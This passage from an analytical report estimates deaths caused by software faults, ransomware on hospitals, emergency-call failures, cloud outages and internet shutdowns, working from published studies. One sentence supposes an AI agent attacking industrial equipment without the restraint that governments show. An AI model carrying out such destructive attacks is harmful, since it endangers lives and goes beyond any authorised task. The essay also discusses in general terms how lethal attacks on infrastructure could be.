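In a detailed 1993 investigation, the computer scientists Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found that an earlier model, the Therac-20, had a similar software fault. That fault hadn't injured anyone, because separate hardware stopped the beam when the settings were unsafe. The manufacturer had left much of that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The operators had also grown used to frequent, cryptic error messages, many of which they could dismiss by pressing a key. Leveson and Turner warned against blaming the accidents on a single programming mistake, since the designers had also removed a protection and the manufacturer was slow to believe reports of injuries.

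Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed far more people, 346 in total. The plane's flight control software, MCAS, pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the plane was pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after another false reading, killing 157 people.

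MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do, so the fault was in the design rather than a coding error. Investigators also criticised maintenance, pilot training and the information Boeing had given airlines. The Lion Air plane that crashed had the same problem on its previous flight, but that crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor MCAS was using and landed safely. Survival depended partly on whether the crew worked out what was happening in time. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors and can't keep pushing the nose down.

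A fault in industrial control equipment also contributed to three deaths in 1999, when a petrol pipeline burst in Bellingham, Washington, and the fuel caught fire, killing three young people. Shortly before the pipeline burst, the operators' control computers had stopped responding properly. US accident investigators concluded that the operators could probably have prevented the rise in pressure if the computers had kept working. Earlier damage to the pipe and a faulty valve also contributed to the accident.

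### Whether an attack on operational technology has killed anyone

No authority appears to have publicly attributed a death to a cyberattack on operational technology. Ransomware in hospitals belongs in a separate category because it mostly locks records and other office systems. The pagers that killed at least a dozen people in Lebanon in September 2024 exploded when a radio message set off explosives hidden inside them. A cyberattack on a machine, by contrast, has to do its damage with whatever energy is already there.

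Accidental software faults have killed hundreds of people, while deliberate attacks have apparently killed nobody. The main reason is probably that the attacks hit equipment that takes longer to hurt people. A Therac-25 patient lay directly under the beam, and an overdose took about a second. The 737 MAX pilots had minutes. Food in a freezer takes hours to spoil, and staff could see that it was ruined and throw it away before anyone ate it. Most attacks on water and power have also left time for someone to switch to manual control. An attack on a machine that can injure people within seconds would be much more dangerous, and the low toll so far is little evidence of how many people such an attack would kill.

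Industrial equipment has also had better protection than its controllers. Hackers could use a weak password to change a freezer's settings, but they couldn't stop sprinklers from responding to heat. To cause a disaster at a chemical plant, they would have to understand the process, defeat several protections and keep operators from noticing. That used to take specialist knowledge and months of planning, Wilson writes. Hackers now use AI to find weaknesses and understand unfamiliar machines, KJZZ reports, so hackers' lack of expertise may protect people less than it did.

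The attackers' motives may also have kept the toll down. A government that ruins food can frighten people and cost its enemy money while giving it less reason to retaliate than a massacre would. An attacker who doesn't fear retaliation, or an AI agent with no such aims, might not show the same restraint. It is hard to tell how much restraint has mattered, because nobody can observe the attacks that governments decided against.

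Some deaths may also have gone unnoticed. If each of the 225,000 Ukrainian customers in 2015 was a household of two or three people, and all of them lost power for the full six hours, the outage amounted to about 140,000 person-days. At Ukraine's usual death rate, five or six of those people would have died in that time anyway, so nobody could have detected one or two extra deaths in the statistics. Studies of much longer blackouts have found excess deaths, so a blackout with no attributed deaths may still have caused some.

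The refrigeration attacks give a rough upper limit on deaths from a larger attack of the same kind. Hackers affected about 800 sites in October and November, with no known deaths. Even assuming any death would have been reported, the true rate could still be as high as about one death for every 270 sites. The security company Forescout found nearly 13,000 refrigeration services exposed to the internet in 99 countries. If hackers attacked all of them, about 50 people would die at that rate. The real number would probably be much lower if nearly all the sites were shops closed for the night. It could be higher if many stored blood or vaccines, or if the fires started while people were inside.

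The calculation also assumes that help would be as easy to get as it was in 2026. In Athens, a technician needed two hours to regain control of one butcher's refrigeration unit. At that rate, technicians would need 1,400 hours for 700 sites and 26,000 hours for 13,000 sites. A blood bank whose staff couldn't fix the problem themselves might have to compete with supermarkets for the same technicians.

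## Patient deaths when hospitals lose their computers

Hospitals provide the best evidence so far on how many people die when computers stop working. Criminals have attacked hospitals with ransomware often enough for researchers to compare thousands of patients in the affected hospitals with similar patients elsewhere. Death rates rose during the attacks, but staff at a single hospital would rarely notice the increase, because some patients die every week anyway.

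### How a computer failure delays treatment

A hospital that loses its computers still has its staff, drugs and most of its equipment, but its staff can't easily share information. In February 2026 a ransomware attack cut off the University of Mississippi Medical Center from its electronic records. Its emergency rooms stayed open and doctors wrote on paper, but the centre closed all 35 of its clinics and cancelled elective operations, as Lyngaas reported in *Major cyberattack forces closure of clinics across Mississippi* (2026).

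Doctors use a patient's record to check for allergies, current medicines and earlier illnesses. Without it, they have to ask the patient, who may be confused or unconscious. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies of cyberattacks on hospitals. If staff missed an allergy when a patient was admitted, they were unlikely to discover it later on the ward. Some cancer specialists had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory.

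A hospital's laboratory may still be able to analyse blood, but if it can't send the results to the ward by computer, staff have to write them down and carry them. One hospital worker reported a four-hour delay for troponin test results. Troponin is a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle and helps doctors diagnose a heart attack. Heart muscle keeps dying while an artery stays blocked, so a patient who would have survived with prompt treatment may die after a four-hour wait.

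Imaging matters just as much for strokes. Most strokes come from a clot and some from a bleed. A drug that dissolves clots can save a patient with a clot but kill one with a bleed, so doctors need a brain scan before giving it. A hospital that can't scan patients or read the pictures usually asks ambulances to go elsewhere, which is called diversion. A small hospital in New Hampshire did this in November 2026, according to Topping's *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident* (2026). In a city, diversion may add a few minutes to the trip, but John Riggi of the American Hospital Association told Lyngaas that in rural areas the next hospital may be more than 100 miles away.

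Even short delays in care may lead to deaths. Researchers at Vanderbilt University found that after a data breach, hospitals took 2.7 minutes longer to give suspected heart attack patients an electrocardiogram, and as many as 36 more patients died per 10,000 heart attacks (Krebs on Security, 2019). The computers in those hospitals were mostly working, and the researchers linked the delays to security repairs after the breach. Hospitals with poor security may also have had other problems, so the extra minutes may not explain all of the extra deaths.

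Straw and colleagues collected 316 descriptions of harm to patients, 184 of them from Reddit posts. Anonymous posts are useful for learning how a failure can hurt someone, such as when a broken paging system stops a nurse from reaching a doctor, but they can't show how often this happens.

Hospitals prepare for these failures, but many doubt that their preparations would last. In a survey of 284 people who buy cybersecurity for European hospitals, 59% were confident that their hospital could operate safely for 24 hours without its main records system, but only 14% were confident that it could for 72 hours (ITPro, *Hospital cyber attacks are increasingly hitting patient care*).

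### The rise in deaths during ransomware attacks

A hospital that loses its computers for a week provides less care. That could kill patients, or it could be harmless, because doctors order many tests and treatments that don't help. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, tested whether more patients die, using insurance claims from Medicare, the US government programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. They matched the claims to a list of ransomware attacks from 2016 to 2021, including 74 that affected 163 hospitals.

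The number of patients at an attacked hospital fell by 17% to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract reprinted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The researchers' earlier manuscript, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces?*, reports that hospitals treated 26% fewer patients who arrived by ambulance and that their outpatient imaging revenue fell by 44%.

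To measure deaths, the researchers focused on patients who were already in hospital when the attack began and compared them with patients who had left in the previous five weeks. That comparison alone would be misleading, because people with long stays are more likely to be in hospital on any given day and tend to be sicker. The researchers therefore made the same comparison at hospitals that weren't under attack and checked how much larger the gap in deaths was at the attacked ones. They also adjusted for age, earlier illnesses, intensive care and other differences.

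Neprash and colleagues used two comparison groups. The first was similar hospitals in the same state but in a different local market, so that they wouldn't be receiving the attacked hospital's patients. The second was hospitals that ransomware hit at least five weeks later. The table gives the results from their supplement, with 95% ranges calculated from its standard errors.

| Patients already in hospital | Comparison hospitals | Average death rate | Change during the attack | 95% range |
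|---|---|---|---|---|
| At attacked hospitals | Matched hospitals | 3.74% | +1.27 points | 0.4 to 2.1 |
| At attacked hospitals | Hospitals attacked later | 3.64% | +1.40 points | 0.5 to 2.3 |
| At other hospitals in the same market | Matched hospitals | 4.00% | +0.13 points | −0.2 to 0.4 |

The first two results are rises of 34% and 38% in the death rate. Chance alone probably doesn't explain them, but the true rise could be anywhere from 11% to 63%. Hackers tended to hit larger hospitals, which would bias the results if those hospitals were already getting worse. However, a hospital's recent death rate didn't predict when it would be attacked.

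The estimate seems sensitive to how the researchers did the analysis. The earlier manuscript found a rise of only 0.77 points against its main comparison group, and chance would produce a result that large about 7% of the time. Without the two biggest attacks, the final analysis still found a rise of 1.15 points against matched hospitals, but the 95% range just included zero.

The earlier manuscript also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Perhaps some of the patients who died during an attack would otherwise have gone home and died there a week or two later. Or the 30-day count may include so many unrelated deaths that a small rise is hard to detect.

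The published study estimates that the attacks killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients in six years, or about one a month, according to Straw and colleagues. The security company ThreatDown quotes an earlier estimate of 42 to 67. The range of 69 to 76 seems to reflect only the choice of comparison hospitals, so the full uncertainty is wider. Dividing either number by the matching rise in the death rate gives about 5,400 patients exposed to an attack. Applying the 95% ranges for that rise to those patients gives about 20 to 125 deaths.

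These totals leave out younger patients and older people who get Medicare coverage through private insurers. They also seem to leave out patients who arrived after an attack had started. The earlier manuscript estimated that the death rate among patients admitted in the first week rose by 13% to 15%. That estimate is less reliable because a hospital under attack can change which patients it accepts.

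### Emergency departments near the attacked hospitals

On 1 May 2021 ransomware infected a San Diego health system whose four hospitals had more than 1,300 beds and treated about a quarter of the county's inpatients. The disruption lasted four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) studied two nearby emergency departments that belonged to a different health system and had working computers.

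| Two neighbouring emergency departments | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Typical wait for a treatment area | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
| Typical time to a brain scan | 19 minutes | 18 minutes | 20 minutes |

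The neighbouring hospitals had more than twice as many stroke patients, but those patients didn't wait longer for a scan or treatment. Staff probably treated the most urgent patients first and made others wait, and 202 more people gave up and left. Some of those people may have been seriously ill, but Dameff and colleagues didn't measure deaths. They also didn't compare the results with another city, so part of the increase could have come from the season or the changing pandemic.

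Pham, Loo and colleagues studied cardiac arrests at hospitals next to those hit by the same attack. Among people whose hearts had stopped before they reached hospital, the share who survived without serious brain damage fell from 40% to 4.5%, as Straw and colleagues report. The number of patients must have been small, since one survivor among 22 would give a rate of 4.5%. The earlier rate of 40% is unusually high for this kind of cardiac arrest, so survival in the month before the attack may have been high by chance.

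Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths nationwide among patients already in neighbouring hospitals. The earlier manuscript reported none among newly admitted patients there either, although these hospitals took in nearly all the emergency patients that the attacked hospitals lost. A rise of about a tenth would still fit the data. The study also averages severe attacks with mild ones, and it can't count people who died in an ambulance on a longer journey. It therefore doesn't rule out a rise in deaths from cardiac arrest near the worst attacks.

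### Shorter failures that hit many hospitals at once

The WannaCry ransomware infected more than 80 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) in May 2017. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients per day that week. Dameff and colleagues report that the study found no difference in deaths, and point out that the attack lasted less than 24 hours.

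A later study, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, found that NHS organisations affected by WannaCry scored about seven points higher on an index of hospital deaths for 2017. If 100 on that index means the expected number of deaths, WannaCry can hardly explain the difference. A one-week disruption would have had to raise that week's deaths to more than four times their normal level to lift the year's figure by 7%. Hospitals with old computers may also have been short of money and staff, which could explain the higher score.

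The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 affected far more hospitals, and someone had to repair each crashed computer by hand. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used data from a system that was already contacting hospitals' servers every few hours to look for ransomware attacks. The system detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34%. It normally recorded about six failures a day among the connections that hospitals use to share records, but it recorded 128 on 19 July.

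The researchers identified 1,098 services that had gone down. They classed 239 as directly relevant to patients, including systems for viewing scans, reading health records and monitoring babies' heartbeats during labour. Many of the others were services such as donation pages and software still being tested. Most of the services with a measured recovery time were back within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than two days.

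The study measured servers rather than patients, so it doesn't show whether anyone died. A server that didn't respond to the outside world might still have worked inside the hospital. The researchers also couldn't see a crashed computer on a ward if the hospital's public servers were working.

### Deaths that people have linked to a particular attack

In the best-known case, ransomware closed the emergency department of the University Clinic in Düsseldorf, Germany, in September 2020. A woman with an aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, had to go to a hospital 32 kilometres away and died. Prosecutors opened a negligent homicide investigation against the unknown attackers, as xoelrdgz recounts in *when hospitals go dark* (2026). The prosecutors did not find that the attack had caused her death.

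The attack delayed her treatment, but it would be hard to prove that she would have lived without the delay, because a burst aneurysm often kills even people who reach a hospital quickly.

A baby born at an Alabama hospital during a 2019 ransomware attack later died, and the family sued the hospital, according to WAMC's *a cyberattack on one hospital can disrupt an entire network* (2023). Straw and colleagues write that the first lawsuit linking a cyberattack to an infant's death ended in a settlement, which leaves the cause unproven.

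The evidence is stronger for a death in London. On 3 June 2024 a criminal group called Qilin attacked Synnovis, a company that runs laboratories for hospitals and family doctors. The attack slowed the hospitals' blood tests and disrupted more than 10,000 appointments. The NHS trust that runs King's College Hospital later confirmed that one patient had died unexpectedly. It said "a long wait for a blood test result" was among the contributing factors, according to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*.

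The trust based this on a patient safety investigation (The Record's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death, says Britain's NHS*). Investigators in such cases are meant to find everything that went wrong, and they don't have to decide whether the patient would have survived with a faster result. The finding is still more informative than a lawsuit, because the trust had the medical records and little reason to exaggerate its own failure. Straw and colleagues cite reports of 170 cases of patient harm from the Synnovis attack, of which this was the only confirmed death.

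Investigators would probably miss most of the deaths that Neprash and colleagues estimated, because the total of 69 to 76 amounts to less than one Medicare death for every two attacked hospitals. In 2021 the US cybersecurity agency studied the effects of a cyberattack on hospitals and couldn't directly connect the attack to an increase in deaths (Michigan Public, 2023).

### If one hospital in ten were offline for a week

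The ransomware study can be used to estimate the deaths from a larger failure. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* counts 4,531 general hospitals for short-term care in the United States. According to the ransomware study's supplement, a typical hospital that wasn't attacked admits about 2,275 Medicare patients a year, and 2.6% of them die there. If those averages hold nationwide, about 268,000 Medicare patients die in hospital each year, or about 5,150 a week.

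Suppose one hospital in ten loses its computers for a week, and these hospitals are average in size and scattered around the country. About 515 of their Medicare patients would have died that week anyway. If deaths rose by 34% to 38%, about 175 to 195 more of these patients would die. The full 95% range for the rise gives 55 to 325 additional deaths.

A rougher method gives a similar result. The real attacks caused 69 to 76 deaths at 163 hospitals, so at the same rate 453 hospitals would have about 190 to 210 deaths. This estimate is probably a little high, because the attacked hospitals were larger than average.

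Several other adjustments would change the estimate:

- The full rise may apply only to patients who were in hospital when the computers failed. If half of the week's deaths were among new arrivals, and their risk rose by only 13% to 15%, the total would fall to between 120 and 135.
- Medicare doesn't cover most younger people. If its patients account for three-quarters of hospital deaths, including everyone else would raise the original estimate to between 235 and 260.
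- A week may be too short. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts the average hospital disruption after a successful attack at more than 24 days. If the risk stayed equally high for 24 days, there would be 600 to 670 extra Medicare deaths.

The last adjustment is especially uncertain. Clinicians in San Diego thought the first two weeks were the worst, because staff later found ways to work around the missing systems. But exhausted staff and a growing backlog could make the third week more dangerous than the first.

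If these hospitals serve a tenth of the US population, about 34 million people, the week is nearly 240 million person-days. The original estimate therefore works out to about 0.8 extra deaths per million person-days. That estimate counts only Medicare patients in hospital, so the rate for a wider internet failure would also have to include people who died at home.

The same method suggests that nobody found a rise in deaths after the CrowdStrike failure because any rise would have been too small to detect. About 31 Medicare patients would normally die across 759 average hospitals in six hours. Even if the failure had disrupted all of those hospitals as badly as a ransomware attack, it would have caused only 10 to 12 extra deaths. About 740 Medicare patients die in US hospitals on an ordinary day, and that number varies by about 27 by chance alone.

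### If neighbouring hospitals were offline too

The calculation so far assumes that ambulances can take patients to a hospital with working computers. That has usually been possible, but the share of ransomware attacks on American healthcare providers that affected more than one facility rose from 18% in 2016 to 70% in 2021, according to Lawfare's *New Data Quantifies Ransomware Attacks on Healthcare Providers*. Computer systems can also fail at many hospitals at once because the hospitals depend on the same company, as happened at hundreds of British hospitals and surgeries in the November 2026 Microsoft outage (The National).

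As more of a region's hospitals go offline, the burden on the rest grows slowly at first and then very quickly. Suppose every offline hospital turns away a fifth of its patients. If 10% of the hospitals are offline, the rest have to take about 2% more patients than usual. If half are offline, the rest have to take 20% more. If 90% are offline, the rest have to treat almost three times their usual number.

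If every hospital in a region is offline, patients can't be diverted to a working one nearby. The hospitals have to accept the patients they would have turned away, or those patients go without treatment. In the one-in-ten example, the affected hospitals would normally admit about 20,000 Medicare patients in a week, and the fifth they would have turned away is 4,000 people. Nobody has measured how many of them would die. If overcrowding and delay raised their risk of death by five percentage points, another 200 would die, roughly doubling the total to between 375 and 395. An increase of one point would mean another 40 deaths instead of 200.

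The effect would be worst in rural areas. Straw and colleagues cite research showing that the nearest hospital that hadn't been attacked was four to seven times further from rural hospitals than from urban ones. A region of small towns could therefore have more deaths than a city even if fewer of its hospitals failed.

If every hospital in the country lost its computers for a week, the rise in the death rate measured in the ransomware study would alone cause about 1,750 to 1,950 extra deaths among Medicare patients. If a fifth of new patients also faced the same five-point added risk, the total would be 3,700 to 3,950. That is about 20 times the original estimate, for ten times as many hospitals. Hospitals couldn't borrow staff or laboratory time from a neighbour that was working normally, so the death rate among patients already on the wards might also rise more than it did in the study.

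A count of deaths that stopped after a week would miss some of them. A cyberattack that disrupted Irish hospitals in 2021 interrupted radiotherapy for cancer patients. Straw and colleagues describe five cases in which the break in treatment gave tumour cells a chance to multiply. A patient harmed this way could die months or years after the computers were working again.

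## Failures of emergency calls, cloud services and national internet links

A failed emergency call can delay an ambulance for someone having a heart attack at home, even if the hospital's computers are working. Phone companies lost thousands of emergency calls in France in 2021 and hundreds in Australia in 2025, and officials linked deaths to both failures. Recent failures of cloud services and office software disrupted far more people, but nobody appears to have publicly linked a death to any of them.

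### The Optus failure in Australia

Just after midnight on 18 September 2025, engineers started a routine firewall upgrade on the network of Optus, Australia's second-largest phone company. For more than 14 hours, most calls to Triple Zero, the national emergency number, failed from affected Optus phones in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and parts of New South Wales. Optus commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott, a business executive. Only 150 of 605 emergency calls connected, according to an account of the review published by TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications association.

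Optus had given its contractor, Nokia, incorrect instructions. Nokia then locked a gateway, equipment that calls pass through, without first diverting the traffic. Ordinary calls failed briefly and then moved to other gateways. But each emergency call had to register with the network again, and most failed to connect by another route. Customers could still make ordinary calls, so they had no reason to suspect that their phones wouldn't work in an emergency.

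In Australia, if a phone's own network can't carry an emergency call, the phone is supposed to "camp on" to any other network within reach. Only 66 of the 605 calls got through that way, and another 84 got through by a different route inside Optus. Schott found that camping on could take 40 to 60 seconds, during which the caller might hear nothing. iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on* reports that people in an emergency are unlikely to wait that long.

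A short timer probably made this worse. Optus phones spent only ten seconds trying to connect an emergency call before they tried something else, while other Australian companies allowed 150 to 600 seconds. Optus had shortened the timer because one model of phone couldn't reconnect to Triple Zero after a failed call, but the change may have stopped some emergency calls from connecting. Some phones also wasted time searching for 3G networks that no longer existed.

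Nearly all of the 14 hours passed before Optus understood the problem, and the repair then took minutes. Alerts began soon after the work started, but Nokia assumed the planned upgrade had caused them. Optus monitored emergency calls as a national total, which hid a failure in a few states. From 10:13 a.m., five customers rang Optus to say they couldn't reach Triple Zero, but call-centre staff were following a script and didn't pass on any of the reports. Optus tested emergency calls only after South Australia's ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 p.m.

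Telstra, the Optus rival that answers Triple Zero calls for the whole country, didn't notice the Optus outage either. It told a Senate inquiry that 66 extra calls from other networks, spread over 14 hours and three states and territories, were too few to notice (iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*).

The estimated death toll has fallen since the outage. Early reports linked four deaths to it (Information Age, *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*). A senior official, James Chisholm, told senators that there were three (*Senate Estimates Opening Statement*). Optus now says two, and coroners were still investigating in September 2026 (The Point, *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*). A coroner might find that an ambulance would have arrived too late anyway.

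The true number could also be higher than two, because the count depends on someone checking on each person whose call failed. The Senate inquiry's final report called the process for these checks "fragmented" and asked for a review of it (Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra’s hands*). The inquiry also wanted phones to be able to switch to another company's network during any outage. The communications regulator, ACMA (2026), has sued Optus, alleging 1,005 breaches of its duties on emergency calls.

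### The Orange failure in France

On 2 June 2021 a fault at Orange, the largest French phone company, disrupted emergency calls across France from 4:45 p.m. until about midnight. The French cybersecurity agency (ANSSI) and several government inspectorates investigated the failure and published their findings in *Évaluation de la gestion par l'opérateur Orange de la panne* (2021).

Most emergency call centres were still on France's old telephone network, while most callers were on newer, internet-based ones. Orange used call servers to translate between the two. During maintenance, its engineers entered instructions on these servers in the wrong order, which opened a route in for calls before the calls had a route out. The calls piled up in the servers' memory and triggered a software bug that made the servers restart repeatedly. Without the bug, the mistake would have blocked calls for 15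 minutes at most. The engineers had made the same change on all the servers within minutes, so none was left to take over.

Bouygues Telecom, a rival company, noticed the problem almost immediately because it monitored calls to emergency numbers separately. Orange didn't, and took nearly an hour to realise that the fault was affecting emergency services and two hours to tell the authorities. The Paris fire brigade started trying to reach Orange at 5:10 p.m. and got through at 6:35.

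Meanwhile, the ambulance service in Lille set up a ten-digit number on a hospital phone line that used another company's network. By the next morning, officials had introduced about 400 substitute numbers in 90 of the country's departments. The health ministry told people to keep redialling, because calls were failing at random and often got through eventually. ANSSI concluded that the emergency services' efforts had considerably limited the harm.

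Some of the substitute numbers didn't help. When someone dials 15 for an ambulance, the network converts it into the ten-digit number of the nearest call centre. Officials published some of those ten-digit numbers as an alternative, but calls to them went through the same broken servers, and mobile numbers worked better. Orange knew about the problem but didn't warn anyone.

Orange (2021) estimated that about 11,800 emergency calls, or 11%, didn't get through. ANSSI couldn't verify this estimate, which includes people who hung up before the call connected. Officials received reports of six deaths that might have been linked to the failure, including a two-year-old whose heart had stopped at home. The link is uncertain because only about one person in ten survives a cardiac arrest outside hospital even when the phones work.

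### Deaths per failed call

Australia had two deaths among 455 failed calls, or about one in 230, while France had six among 11,800, or about one in 2,000. Part of the gap is probably due to different counting methods. The Australian figure includes each phone number only once, while a French caller who redialled five times may have added five failed calls to the total. Redialling also seems to have worked more often in France.

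An earlier Optus failure suggests that the Australian rate is too high to apply elsewhere. In November 2023, 10.2 million Optus subscribers lost service. Optus first reported 229 failed emergency calls, then raised the figure to at least 2,697 two months later, according to the Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*. At one death per 230 failed calls, about 12 people would have died, but no deaths appear to have been publicly linked to that outage. People may have gone straight to a neighbour for help because their phones had plainly stopped working, or there may have been deaths that nobody connected with the outage.

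The French figures allow a rough estimate of how many people would die if all emergency calls failed. If 11,800 calls were 11% of the total, people made about 107,000 calls during those seven hours. If every call had failed, with the same number of deaths per failed call, about 55 people would have died. France has about 67 million people, so seven hours is roughly 20 million person-days, and the rate would be about 2.7 deaths per million person-days. That is more than three times the rate of 0.8 estimated earlier for a week in which one American hospital in ten lost its computers.

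The figure of 2.7 could be too high, because some of the six people would have died anyway. But I think it is more likely too low for a complete failure.

 Redialling doesn't help if every call fails, and officials can't publish a substitute number if no other network is working.

### Failures of cloud services and office software

In October 2025, two automated programs that updated Amazon Web Services' domain name system (DNS) records interfered with each other and left an entry blank. The resulting outage lasted about 15 hours, but nobody appears to have linked a death to it.

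The Amazon cloud outage had at least one odd physical effect. Eight Sleep sells a mattress cover that heats and cools the bed, and its controls depended on Amazon's cloud. During the outage, some owners complained that their beds had become too hot or were stuck upright. They could get up or pull out the plug, so this was a nuisance rather than a danger. Eight Sleep then added Bluetooth control for when its servers are down. The same dependence would matter much more in a device that its user couldn't switch off or do without.

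In October 2026 organisations took some of their own services offline. Researchers using AI had found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, and on 21 October organisations hurried to fix them before hackers could use them. The US cybersecurity agency advised them to install the fixes or take vulnerable systems offline. The disruption affected banks, airlines, phone companies and government services, as well as Wikipedia and parts of the BBC's website, according to IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*. No deaths appear to be linked to the closures. An organisation that closes its own website is in a much better position than a hospital locked out by ransomware, because it still has its data and staff and can reopen once the fix is in place.

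The Microsoft outage that began on 12 November 2026 was a cascading failure. A software defect had gone unnoticed since July in the gateway servers that handle traffic to Microsoft's online services. According to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026), a routine switch in the Teams chat service sent extra traffic to these servers when about 14% of their capacity was already unavailable. Some servers stopped responding and their traffic moved to the others, which then began to fail too. At the worst point more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Microsoft needed more than 24 hours to restore everything.

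During the outage, staff in British hospitals, family doctors' surgeries and community health services lost email and other systems they used to share patient information, according to Business Standard, which cites the Guardian. Unlike staff at the hospitals in the ransomware studies, they may still have had access to patients' records, and a doctor who couldn't email a colleague could presumably still telephone. Nobody appears to have linked a death to the outage, though there doesn't seem to be a published study that looked for one.

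### The American ground stop

On the afternoon of 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures nationwide for more than four hours because the communications network serving its air traffic control centres had become unreliable. IBTimes UK reports that old equipment became unstable after receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds. A contractor had been installing a new router at a radio site in Arkansas, and the network stabilised after the FAA blocked that site and another in Texas.

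More than 3,000 flights bound for US airports were in the air when the FAA stopped departures nationwide, according to The Watchers' *FAA grounds all departing flights across the US after communications outage* (2026). Controllers had intermittent gaps in their communications and radar. Planes already in the air continued to their destinations or diverted to other airports (Homeland Security News Wire's *When the Skies Stop* (2026)). The FAA accounted for every flight. CityNews' *Could everything be broken?* (2026) incorrectly says that the authorities ordered every plane to land immediately.

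The Homeland Security Secretary said that no lives were ever at risk (ETV Bharat's *What To Know About Flights After Longest Flight Stoppage In US* (2026)). That is probably overstated, since radar gaps with thousands of planes in the air must carry some risk, but the fallback worked. Aviation can respond to a dangerous fault by keeping planes on the ground, where they are safe, but ambulance services can't stop, because their patients get worse while they wait.

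Stopping flights can still cause road deaths if people drive instead. CityNews spoke to a physician assistant in Chicago who was queuing for a hire car to get home with her colleagues. The FAA counted 9,082 cancellations at major airlines that day. Suppose each flight had 100 passengers, and one in ten drove 400 miles instead, two to a car. Their cars would have covered about 18 million miles. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so that driving would be expected to cause about 0.2 deaths. Even if ten times as many people had driven, the two extra deaths would be undetectable among the more than 100 road deaths in the US every day.

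### Countries that lost the internet

Tonga, a Pacific country of about 105,000 people, depended on a single undersea cable to Fiji. On 15 January 2022 a huge volcanic eruption broke it, and the main island had no cable connection for more than five weeks. Some outer islands waited far longer, because the eruption also broke the cable between the islands. At first hardly anyone abroad could find out what had happened. Officials used satellite phones, boats carried messages between islands, and Australia and New Zealand sent aircraft to look for damage. Phone companies restored some international calls by satellite within about a week.

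The government reported three deaths in the first days, all caused by the tsunami. The long loss of internet access could have harmed people more slowly, by delaying aid or interrupting money from relatives abroad, which is worth more than a third of Tonga's economy. But ash had also contaminated drinking water and waves had destroyed homes, so a count of all deaths couldn't separate the effects of the outage from those of the other damage.

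An earlier break in the same cable shows the effect of losing the internet more clearly, because there was no eruption or tsunami. In January 2019 Tonga lost the cable for nearly two weeks, probably because of a ship's anchor. A small satellite link carried the most important traffic, and the phone company kept social media off it to save capacity. No deaths appear to be linked to that break. However, about 26 people, give or take five, would have died in Tonga in those 13 days anyway, so three or four extra deaths would have gone unnoticed.

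Governments also cut off their own countries, often during violence. Iran's government shut down nearly all internet access on 8 January 2026 as protests spread, and kept most people offline for almost three weeks. It also disrupted phone calls. Security forces killed thousands of people during the same period. The government counted a little over 3,000 deaths, and human rights groups gave much higher figures.

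Most of those people died of gunshot wounds. The shutdown may have contributed to some deaths by hiding the killings from the outside world or by stopping wounded people from getting help, but dividing the total by the number of Iranians offline would be meaningless. A better method would be to count only deaths from illnesses such as heart attacks and diabetes, especially in towns that had no protests. About 1,200 people die in Iran on an ordinary day, so even a rise of 2% or 3% over three weeks might be detectable if the records were complete and the government released them.

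Iran had also spent years building a domestic network that can run banks and government services without a connection to the global internet. A shutdown that leaves part of such a network running is less dangerous than a failure that stops those services.

Afghanistan had a shutdown with less violence that could obscure its effects. On 29 September 2025 the Taliban cut off the internet for about 48 hours in a country of more than 40 million people. Most phone service also failed because it relied on the same fibre-optic cables. United Nations aid workers had to use radio and a few satellite links. The shutdown amounted to more than 80 million person-days and was one of the closest examples yet to a whole country losing its communications at once. Afghanistan doesn't register most deaths, so it would be very hard to count the people who died because they couldn't call for help.

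### Why the number of users is a poor guide

No deaths are known from the Microsoft outage, which affected many millions of people, while two are known from the Optus failure, which blocked calls from 455 phones. Most people can go a day without email, but someone calling an emergency number usually can't wait an hour. Few people call one on any given day, so a dangerous failure can look tiny in a company's figures.

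Failed emergency calls are dangerous from the first minute, and each extra hour affects roughly the same number of people in trouble. Optus could have prevented most of the failed calls by acting on the first alerts. Pharmacies and food wholesalers, by contrast, can draw on their stocks during an outage, and none of the cloud failures lasted long enough to show what happens when those stocks run out.

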